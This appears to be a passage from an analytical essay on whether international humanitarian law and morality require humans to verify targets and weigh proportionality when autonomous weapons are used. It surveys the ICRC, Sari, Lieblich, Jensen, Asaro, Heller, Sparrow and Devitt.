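The drafters argued over which people the article should bind. Switzerland and Austria held that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry out these duties. Most states have since taken a broader view. The British military manual applies the duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

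### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, which can follow rules only through people's decisions. Some rules, such as Article 57, expressly address those people. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful. In its view, machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but may not determine, for example, whether an object is a military objective.

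The ICRC's reason for this restriction is that legal status depends on context that a stored target profile cannot capture. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be taking a direct part in hostilities. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire.

Because the weapon selects its own targets once it is active, the ICRC concludes that any determination people must make has to come before activation. At that point they cannot know what will trigger a strike, so they must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period of the operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules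 on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

Nobody could assess in advance every strike an autonomous weapon might make in a busy town over a week. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A weapon that identifies a particular type of enemy submarine by its sound is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of each operation, require effective supervision, and ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

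A weapon is more likely to meet an object that could wrongly trigger it if it searches a larger area or for longer. Suppose such objects turn up at random, on average once per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for an hour, the expected number is 0.01 and the chance of meeting at least one is about 1 per cent. If the same weapon, with the same target profile, searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, the expected number is 0.6 and the chance is about 45 per cent. A commander might reasonably judge in advance that every strike would be lawful in the first case but not in the second.

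### A duty of discretion

The international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) take a stronger position than the ICRC. They argue in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the state must exercise discretion when it uses force against individuals. The fullest statement of the argument cited here is Lieblich's (2016) talk to governments in Geneva, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

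Lieblich argues that war has changed in a way that makes administrative law, the law governing officials, relevant to it. Lawyers once saw war as a struggle between whole nations, in which individuals had no claim to separate consideration. Today a powerful state often fights an armed group on territory where no government can protect the inhabitants, and the state's power over them resembles an official's power over the public. Administrative law requires officials to consider each case on its merits and forbids them to "fetter" their discretion by binding themselves in advance. These requirements exist partly out of respect for the person affected, and partly because nobody can foresee every case well enough to make good decisions by a fixed rule.

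Lieblich connects this duty to the first paragraph of Article 57, under which armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians. He interprets constant care as continuous discretion until the moment someone pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon acts on instructions written earlier, so nobody exercises discretion at that moment.

Lieblich considers three replies. The first is that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software, but he answers that they did so too early. The second is that the commander exercises discretion by deploying the weapon. He doubts that commanders could predict what a sophisticated weapon would do, and thinks that a weapon simple enough to predict would be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. The third is that the weapon could freeze in complex situations, but he objects that recognising a situation as complex itself requires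 discretion.

Lieblich's answer about predictable weapons is too sweeping. The law's standards are complex to apply in a crowded street, but much less complex when the target is an enemy radar in an empty desert. He extends his argument to places without civilians, saying that soldiers are legitimate targets because they pose a threat, so someone must retain discretion over whether a particular soldier still does. But he acknowledges that the law has traditionally allowed attacks on soldiers because of their status. The argument also has little force when the target is an unmanned radar.

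Administrative law also allows more use of advance rules than the argument suggests. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), in which the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, provided it would listen to an applicant with something new to say. By analogy, a commander might set a rule in advance if there were still a way to respond to an unforeseen fact, such as a bus pulling up beside the target.

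Lieblich acknowledges that the law of war does not refer directly to administrative law. His objection is also partly about capability, because it applies only as long as machines lack human-like metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. That is a high standard for a machine to meet. His objection works better as a proposal for developing the law than as an account of what states have already accepted.

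### The four parts of verification

Sari rejects the ICRC's claim by examining what verification involves. He starts from the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular people or objects rather than categories. An attacker must therefore check whether the vehicle on the road is a rocket launcher or a lorry, even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are military objectives. Courts have taken the same approach. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

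Sari divides verification into four parts:

- **Gathering information.** Someone or something observes the vehicle and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability.** The attacker considers how old and how accurate the information is, and whether the enemy may have planted it.
- **Legal characterization.** The attacker decides whether something of this description is a military objective.
- **Individuation.** The attacker confirms that the object about to be struck is the one to which the earlier steps relate.

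In NATO's procedure, different people handle these parts at different stages. Headquarters staff may validate a target weeks before the attack, but they work from a file. Verification is complete only when a crew positively identifies the actual object just before firing. Until then the attacker must keep the information current, because an enemy headquarters, for example, may stop being a military objective if the unit using it moves out.

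Sari then applies the four parts to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars, and the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that uses machine learning to recognise targets. In standard use, a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a specific target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous use, in which people send such a weapon to search an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery whose positions they do not know.

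| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250, in Sari's imagined use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar emissions in its search area | The weapon searches the area and detects possible targets |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon checks each emission against its library | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
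| Legal characterization | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon can change its own target profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on a particular radar and dives at once | The weapon chooses among candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

The Harpy and the SPICE-250 divide the work with people in much the same way, but the SPICE-250 has the harder task. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, the same feature by which people defined the category. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack. The SPICE-250 relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A long tube at an angle may belong to an artillery piece or to a crane. The weapon must also keep track of the right vehicle during its approach. If it could keep learning and adjust its own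 target profiles, it would begin to change the target definition that people had approved.

### Sari's dilemma for the Red Cross

Sari argues that this analysis leaves the ICRC with two options. The first is to insist that people make every legal determination before activation. Every autonomous weapon would then be unlawful, because people cannot finish verifying a target when there is not yet a particular object to classify. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept this conclusion, but not the ICRC, which would ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The second option, which Sari favours, is to give up the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to machines, and ask instead whether a particular machine does its share of the assessment well enough.

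Under tight limits, the weapon's final step need not be a legal determination, although the dilemma assumes it is. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy over a stretch of desert for an hour. She has good evidence that any emitter there that could match the library belongs to the enemy's air defences, so she judges that any match in that area during that hour is a lawful target. When the Harpy finds a match, it establishes only a fact, which together with her legal judgment implies that the emitter is a lawful target.

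Sari comes close to accepting this. He writes that the Harpy's individuation directly applies the operator's characterization and "calls for no separate judgment about the object's identity". The ICRC therefore has a third option, which is to hold that people must make every legal judgment but that a machine may apply one when doing so requires no further legal judgment.

Sari could correctly reply that the commander still has not verified the particular emitter, because verification includes facts about that object that the weapon collects after activation. People can finish their legal judgment before activation but not all of the verification, so the ICRC's account of timing needs correcting. The ICRC itself holds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, and that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

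Sari also objects that nobody can cleanly separate technical tasks from legal ones, because matching an object to a profile is part of carrying out the legal duty. But a task can serve a legal duty without being a legal judgment. A clerk who checks passport numbers against a list helps enforce immigration law without interpreting it.

The third option works only if the commander's general judgment is well founded. It fails for a truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck's status depends on who is using it when the weapon arrives, and the profile cannot contain that information. It also fails if the SPICE-250 searches near a town where cranes and farm machinery resemble artillery. Someone or something must then assess each object further. If people cannot do this in advance and may not leave it to the machine, the attack is unlawful.

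The dilemma therefore shows that the ICRC's position is restrictive, not that it is incoherent. The ICRC reads the law as permitting autonomous weapons only under conditions close to the limits it proposes as treaty rules. Whether states ever agreed to that reading is a separate question.

### Whether the text requires a person

Several legal scholars whom Sari quotes think that the law of war does not reserve judgments for people. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete any step in targeting. William Boothby considers Article 57 "agnostic" about whether a human being takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli holds that all the rules address humans, but that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters within which the machine attacks and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

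Sassòli's view is the most useful of the three because it explains how a duty can remain with people while a tool performs part of the task. It is also close to the ICRC's position in the desert example. But where applying the parameters calls for judgment, the ICRC would require a person, whereas Sassòli's condition could still be met if the machine had the necessary information.

Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. On this view, it limits when and where armed forces may deploy autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

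In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) reviewed the positions of governments and found no consensus. He concluded that the law therefore contains no general requirement that a human make the decision to select and engage targets. His standard is the "best application possible" of the law, not the "best application humanly possible".

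Lack of consensus among states is good evidence that they have not created a new rule. But it does not settle the meaning of a treaty they have already accepted, because parties often disagree about duties that a treaty does contain.

Jensen makes a more direct argument in a companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds that each clause prescribes an analysis without requiring that a person perform it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney regarded human control as a useful means of protecting civilians.

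Jensen also uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks an enemy position in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target properly and trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, without gathering intelligence about the target or making a legal analysis. Such attacks are common, so the law cannot require the person who releases the weapon to verify everything personally.

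But in Ekelhof's example, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed that target, so the example shows only that the pilot may rely on other people. This is evidence against a rule that the last person in the chain must judge the target, but it leaves open whether someone in the chain must do so or everyone may rely on a machine.

### When Article 57 requires the better performer

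Article 57 can require a person to verify the target in a particular attack, even if it never reserves verification for people in general. Sari accepts that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse the lack of a human check. If another available weapon allows a check that reduces the danger to civilians, the attacker may have to use that weapon.

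Article 57 can require more than the minimum performance standard. In the earlier example of identifying vehicles in open desert, the person and the machine both met that standard, but the person was slightly more accurate. An attacker with time and a working video link should therefore use the person, or both if together they make fewer mistakes. If the machine were more accurate, the same reasoning would favour using it.

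Military considerations can affect whether a person must verify the target. If a launcher is about to fire on a town and a human check would take a minute too long, the check may not be feasible. Sari concludes that people may in some cases leave all four parts of verification to the weapon, but only if it can verify targets to the required certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The duty to verify can therefore reserve verification for people in a particular attack, depending on the time available and the quality of the machine.

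### Rules that speak of doubt and recognition

The legal scholar Damian Copeland finds a stronger basis in the law's wording for reserving some functions. According to Sari, Copeland argues in a 2025 book on reviewing autonomous weapons that rules using words such as "recognise" and "doubt" were clearly written with human cognition in mind. A state might therefore require, as a matter of law, that people perform or directly control the functions those rules govern. His clearest example is Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not making an effective contribution to military action.

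Sari replies that the rule prescribes what to do in case of doubt but doesn't specify who must do it. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level treats uncertain objects as civilian, as the rule requires. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the weapon's quality and doesn't depend on whether the weapon has a mind.

But a confidence score can express only some kinds of doubt. Suppose a weapon gives a building a score of 0.98 for how closely it matches the weapon's profile of a command post. A soldier who has heard that families moved in yesterday has good reason to doubt that the building is still a command post, even if it looks the same. The score does not fall, because the profile does not cover who lives there. Engineers could give the weapon access to such reports, but they would have to anticipate which reports matter. This makes Article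 52(3) difficult for a machine to apply to houses and schools, though it doesn't establish that only a human can apply it.

The law does not set the threshold either. Sari finds that Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and excludes "mere speculation". Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Anyone who sets a single threshold before launch must choose one that is acceptable in every situation the weapon may encounter.

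Copeland's argument is strongest if the words "doubt" and "recognise" refer to mental states. But the rules exist to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, and they could do so whether a soldier hesitated or a reliable machine did not fire. The wording supports a state's choice to reserve these functions for humans, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty already obliges every state to do so.

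### Why proportionality is harder

Weighing civilian harm is harder to delegate than verifying a target, because even complete information does not settle the question. Suppose two identical launchers match the same profile. One stands in an empty field and is about to fire on a town, while the other has run out of rockets and is parked beside a clinic. A machine might identify both perfectly, but someone must still decide how much danger to the clinic could be justified to destroy the second launcher.

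Both sides of the comparison also change. The ICRC points out that destroying identical objects can bring different military advantages as the situation develops. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those that follow damage to essential services in a city. Some states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes with a defined common aim. For example, a commander who sends several drones against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to that attack.

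Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target. If the weapon chooses the target, someone or something has to make the assessment after activation. He describes three ways to do this:

- **Return the decision to a person.** The weapon sends what it has observed to someone who can weigh the harm. This slows the attack and requires a means of communication.
- **Let the weapon decide.** Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI lacks the sophistication for such contextual and value-based judgments. The works that he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, and better software could overtake them.
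- **Make the weapon break off.** It abandons any attack that would endanger civilians or their property. This demands less of the technology but greatly restricts its use. A weapon may be able to avoid people in some places, but it will have more trouble avoiding every shed and parked car.

The ICRC wants people to assess all possible strikes in advance. One way would be to plan for the worst permitted case. No permitted strike would be disproportionate if the greatest civilian harm that the weapon may risk would not be excessive in relation to the smallest military advantage that any permitted strike could bring. A commander might judge that destroying any launcher in a valley tonight would justify wrecking an empty barn, but not injuring anyone. She would then program the weapon to hold fire if it detected people nearby.

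In this arrangement the commander does the weighing and the weapon estimates the harm. The ICRC's concern about time applies here, because *A* may fall to almost nothing if a ceasefire begins or the launchers run out of rockets, and even the loss of the barn may then be excessive. The weapon must also be able to tell whether the barn is empty. And the method does not satisfy the separate duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians and civilian objects.

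Jensen sees no legal bar to letting a weapon assess proportionality if it can apply the rule adequately. He cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard, the judgment of a reasonable military commander, could be adapted to computers. But it is difficult to test whether a machine applies the rule adequately. If a commander reviewed 200 practice cases and agreed with the machine's assessment in 190, this would show that their assessments usually match, but not that they are correct.

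Article 57 nevertheless requires people to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that they may expect to be disproportionate. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon therefore needs grounds for believing that its strikes will not cause excessive harm. Today those grounds can come from tight limits on the weapon or from a person who reviews each strike. They could come from the machine's own judgment only if people had good reason to trust it on a question to which they have no agreed answers. This is a very strong practical case for having people weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, although the article's text does not permanently reserve that judgment for them.

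### Answering for a judgment and making it

Part of the dispute comes from confusing duties that people must perform themselves with duties that they must answer for but may delegate. An exam candidate has to sit the exam in person, but a taxpayer may have an accountant or a program prepare a tax return and still be responsible for it. For most of the work of verification, Article 57 is more like the tax rule. It names the people who bear the duty and describes what they must try to achieve, but it does not require them to do all the work themselves.

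Jensen similarly argues that autonomous weapons need not leave a gap in accountability, because responsibility extends beyond the person who fires to the commanders who employ the weapon and the people who develop, review and approve it. But even if many people are responsible, none of them may have known enough to prevent an unlawful attack. A commander who activates a weapon without knowing what it can recognise has not done everything feasible.

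Because people must answer for an attack, they cannot leave three decisions to the weapon: whether to attack, within what limits the weapon may strike, and whether it is reliable enough within those limits. Software can advise them on all three. If it also made these decisions, nobody would have planned or decided upon the attack, and the duties in Article 57 would apply to no one.

Legal judgment is the best candidate for a human-only function under existing law. The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon. Sassòli expects people to define its parameters, and Sari maintains that the law's obligations fall on humans whatever tasks they delegate. None of these positions requires a person to examine each target. The draft rules under discussion in Geneva call for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but, as Sari notes, this could mean that a person must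 either answer for the assessment or make it.

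## Moral arguments for keeping a function human

Existing law holds people responsible for an attack but does not clearly require them to judge each target. Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that morality requires more than the law does. If they are right, a state has a reason to reserve some functions for people even where machines perform better and no treaty forbids using them.

### Three human roles

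*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives people three roles in the use of a weapon. They act as a fail-safe, which keeps a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. They make it possible to hold someone accountable if the weapon's use breaks the law. They also ensure that a moral agent, someone who can understand moral reasons and act on them, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

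A fail-safe does not have to perform the function it protects. If a sentry gun misidentifies a lorry as a rocket launcher, a supervisor who notices in time and stops the gun prevents the harm just as effectively as an operator who must approve every shot. The supervisor is useful because people and software tend to make different mistakes. If the software wrongly accepts 20 lorries in 1,000 as targets and the supervisor catches 18 of them, the gun fires on only 2. But if fog causes both to make the same mistake, the supervisor may catch almost none.

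A second machine with a different sensor might catch as many errors as a person, so the need for a fail-safe is a reason to require a human only if people do the job better. Amoroso and Tamburrini think they do, citing research from 2014 to 2019 in which learning software made strange mistakes that a human operator would easily have noticed. This argument depends on the software's capabilities, so it may not hold for newer machines.

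Accountability requires even less direct involvement. As with the legal duty to verify targets, people can answer for work they delegate, but they have to make some decisions about it beforehand.

Only the role of moral agent appears to require a person to perform the function, because the purpose of that role is to have a person decide. Even here, a supervisor who chooses not to veto an attack has arguably decided to let it happen, provided the supervisor had time to think, which two seconds does not allow.

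Amoroso and Tamburrini think the human control a weapon needs depends on the setting. As a rule, they want a person to choose each target, perhaps from a machine's suggestions. They would let a person merely approve the machine's choice if planners had already picked the target. They would also allow this in places like the high seas or a desert, if a person had confirmed that no civilians were there. A human veto could be enough for purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx guns. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as swarming or searching an area for a long time, would call for more human control.

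### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro makes an objection that does not depend on how well machines perform. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that they ought not to make life-and-death decisions at all, and would require a considered human decision "in each and every use of force". His argument, together with the appeal to dignity that he and others make, comes to this:

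1. It is wrong to kill a person deliberately unless someone has considered whether that killing is justified.
2. Only an agent who can grasp the value of a human life, and who can answer for the decision, can consider this.
3. An autonomous weapon is not such an agent, and no person considers the individual whom it selects.
4. It is therefore wrong to let an autonomous weapon select and kill a person, however accurate it is.

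Asaro supports the second premise by comparing decisions to use force with decisions in court. In his view, no level of performance would justify replacing a judge with a program, because due process includes the right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding. He also points to the military chain of command, in which an officer may delegate the authority to use force to another responsible person and must then oversee that person. He argues that a machine cannot receive this authority because it isn't responsible.

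The comparison with courts supports the argument less well than the comparison with the chain of command, because a soldier under fire gets no hearing and cannot appeal, whether a person or a machine is shooting. But the chain of command may show only that the authority stays with the last person in the chain, who uses the machine as a tool.

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, brought these concerns to governments in a 2013 report. Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy in the use of force even if machines targeted better than people and could save many lives.

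Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's blog. The first premise is much easier to accept in policing than in war. A police officer may shoot someone only because of what that individual is doing. Under the law of war, soldiers may generally attack enemy soldiers because of their status, so an artillery crew can shell an enemy position without considering anyone in it individually.

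The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher raised a similar objection in 2016. He thought people appeal to dignity too freely, and that it makes little difference to the victims of a bombing whether the weapon has a crew. Amanda Sharkey (2018) is more sympathetic to the concern but concedes that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to use several types of objection rather than dignity alone.

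*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states that those who would ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity need a property that all such weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. The obvious candidates fail because other weapons share them. Artillery kills without considering the individual, and a bullet is not a moral agent. Lim (2019) also argues that the capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and autonomous weapons.

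Asaro's supporters could say that shelling unseen soldiers is wrong too. That would be consistent, but their argument would then apply to much of modern warfare, not just to autonomous weapons. Alternatively, they could weaken the first premise so that one decision can cover a group, such as everyone in a certain trench this morning. But then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to that trench has also made the required decision.

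*Crimes of Dispassion* focuses on the attackers, arguing that they are dehumanised along with their targets. On this account, moral restraint weakens when superiors authorise killing and technology makes it routine. The argument does not depend on anything unique to autonomous weapons, only on their weakening restraint more than other weapons do. Part of the argument is a prediction about how crews will behave, which evidence could confirm or refute.

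### Acting for the right reasons

Another argument concerns motives. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser described a racist who joins a just war because it gives him a chance to kill people he hates. He obeys the rules and attacks only lawful targets, but something is still wrong with sending him. They drew a parallel with machines:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
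2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. A machine that decides to kill therefore doesn't do so for the right reasons, even if it chooses exactly the targets that a good soldier would.
4. There is therefore a moral objection to letting a machine make that decision.

They also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine could not reproduce it. But software that learns from examples does not need such a list. The argument about reasons is more durable because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

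The racist has bad reasons, however, while a machine on this account has none. Nobody objects that an ordinary missile lacks good motives, because the relevant motives belong to whoever fired it. Wood (2026) argues that machines do not decide or choose anything, but only execute processes that people set in motion. If so, the third premise does not apply to autonomous weapons, and what matters is whether the reasons of the person who launched the weapon extend to the target it strikes.

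Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier. This soldier sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that real people in combat are nothing like this. A terrified soldier who fires at a shape in a doorway may not be acting for a good reason, or for any reason he could state.

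Heller's evidence weakens the argument but does not refute it. People also break promises, yet promises still bind them. But the evidence does show that a person who is given the decision can make it for good reasons and may not, so anyone who relies on this argument should also care about how armed forces train and supervise their soldiers.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks what moral argument remains for keeping the decision human if a weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He expects machines to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea than in close fighting in cities, where they may never meet it.

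Asaro's partial answer is to let the better machine advise a person. Suppose that among 1,000 civilian vehicles, a soldier working alone would attack 30 and a machine working alone would attack 10. If every attack requires both the machine's proposal and the soldier's approval, at most 10 of the vehicles will be attacked, and fewer if the soldier catches any of the machine's errors. Critics can therefore insist on human approval without accepting the soldier's error rate.

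But the arrangement takes time, and the soldier will also reject some lawful targets. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, either a delay or a mistaken refusal could lead to civilian deaths. Heller's challenge therefore matters mainly in urgent cases, where a defender of human decisions has to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold the principle.

### Mercy

Some critics value the human decision because people can choose not to kill. Heller thinks Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, probably hold a version of this view. The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the related worry that machines' strict compliance with the law of war could make them incompatible with its humanitarian spirit. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may lawfully shoot him but can also let him go.

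Heller replies that sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences, which are more likely to make war less humane, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel fear and anger. The first claim is plausible if the man in the river returns to his post and shells a village, but less so if his side is about to surrender. Either way, to allow for mercy, a weapon's design need only let someone see the person under attack and withhold force. A machine could do everything before that.

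### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about blame in his article *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. If a truly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its programmer, the commander who used it and the machine.
3. The programmer gave warning that the weapon might err and could not control what it did later. The commander could not control its choices either. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
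4. Nobody can fairly bear responsibility, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the accountability argument in legal terms. Criminal liability for a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Commanders, engineers and the officials who approved the weapon could each point to their limited part in the decision and to the machine's unpredictability, and a court might find that none of them had the required state of mind.

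The argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect*, contrasts a minimal sense of autonomy, in which a weapon can do something significant without direct human oversight, with a very strong sense, in which it is a moral agent with free will. A machine autonomous in the strong sense could bear responsibility itself. A minimally autonomous weapon, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, may be predictable enough for its user to be responsible for what it does. The responsibility gap arises only for machines between these two, which are too independent for people to be responsible for their actions but are not yet moral agents.

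A commander who launches an autonomous weapon without being able to foresee roughly what it will do can be held responsible for taking that risk. Her fault would be recklessness, which may seem too minor a charge if forty people are dead. But it is a familiar charge, and the prospect of facing it gives her a reason not to launch.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in a 2016 reply to Sparrow that an autonomous weapon may be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. Engineers design bridges to a tolerance, a level of failure that society accepts in order to have bridges. If a properly built and maintained bridge collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller held that the same could be true of autonomous weapons, and that the important moral question is whether the weapon redistributes the risks of war fairly. A weapon that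 protected soldiers by exposing more civilians to attack would be hard to defend on this basis.

Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow by moving responsibility to an earlier stage. If a regulator accepts one wrongful strike in 1,000 and the weapon stays within that limit, the regulator is responsible for having chosen it. They therefore concluded that the public has a responsibility to regulate how these weapons are designed and made. This is a good answer to Sparrow if somebody sets the tolerance and checks that the weapon meets it, but otherwise the comparison with bridges fails.

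### When one party acts and another answers

Engineers who study function allocation encountered a milder form of this problem in airliners. They distinguish authority (who performs a function) from responsibility (who is accountable for the outcome). The autopilot and related systems control much of a flight, but the crew remain responsible for its safety. Engineers call it a mismatch when one party has the authority and another has the responsibility.

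The engineer Amy Pritchett and her colleagues modelled different ways of dividing work between pilots and autopilots. For each, they counted the mismatches, meaning functions that one party performs and another answers for. They then simulated the arrangements to see which gave the crew the least work. One could count the mismatches for a sentry gun in the same way. If software detects a vehicle, matches it to a description, confirms the target and fires, while an operator answers for all four functions, there are four mismatches. Requiring the operator to confirm each target leaves three. The count gives every mismatch equal weight, although a wrong confirmation may kill someone and a wrong detection is usually checked again.

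Pilots can accept such mismatches because they have trained with the autopilot, can see what it is doing and can disconnect it. A gun operator without these advantages is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Asaro goes further, arguing that deliberately designing a system without responsible and accountable people is itself unethical.

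A designer can remove a mismatch by giving the function to the person who answers for it. The alternative is to move the responsibility. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes legislation under consideration in Australia that would make the company behind a self-driving system liable for accidents the system causes while driving. But Devitt thinks war is different because an attack carries out a state's political intentions, and is legitimate only if its consequences can be traced to specific people in the chain of command.

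### Decisions made in advance

People cannot usefully monitor some weapons that act within seconds, or an underwater drone that may do almost nothing for weeks. Devitt therefore proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander decides before deployment what the system may and may not do while she cannot intervene.

To prepare a directive, the commander rehearses the operation in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow the simulation down for a fast weapon and speed it up for a slow one, so that she can follow the weapon's behaviour and change its instructions. The directive then records the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the permitted missions, the legal limits, her goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. In Devitt's view, she can bear moral responsibility only if she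 decides freely, has the relevant information and is competent to use it. She therefore could not bear it if her staff had shown her only the successful tests.

Devitt's proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that these documents often fail to affect important outcomes, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed, but hopes that weapons will be easier to plan for, since commanders can restrict them to a few functions and a machine won't depart from its authorised actions.

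But the comparison also counts against the proposal. A doctor or relative reads a patient's directive and works out how it applies to what has happened, so the directive guides a later human decision, whereas a control directive replaces one. The patient is also deciding about her own life, while the commander is deciding about other people's.

Wood thinks decisions made in advance are enough. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he locates meaningful control in the policy loop. He argues that if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a particular grid square and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon extends the soldier's will, and the soldier's intention makes each vehicle it strikes a target. Wood says this remains true even if the weapon hits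 a bulldozer, provided the soldier understood the weapon and knew of the risk.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some advance decisions but set a much stricter limit on them. They attribute every strike to the person who fires a salvo of missiles at a specific line of enemy tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But they see a missing link between the human decision and the strike when someone gives the British Brimstone missile a "kill box", an area in which to find its own target. They note that an early version of Brimstone, which could only work autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

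In a hypothetical case, a commander sees eight tanks, and nothing else, parked in a field at midnight. She orders an autonomous weapon to destroy all armoured vehicles there between two and four in the morning.

| What the weapon strikes | Did she decide to attack it? |
|---|---|
| One of the eight tanks | Yes, she saw it and chose it |
| A ninth tank, which arrives at three | She decided to attack any tank there, without knowing about this one |
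| A bulldozer that the weapon takes for a tank | No, though she may have accepted the risk of such a mistake |
| One of the eight tanks, as its crew climb out with their hands up | Her order covers it, but her reason for attacking no longer holds |

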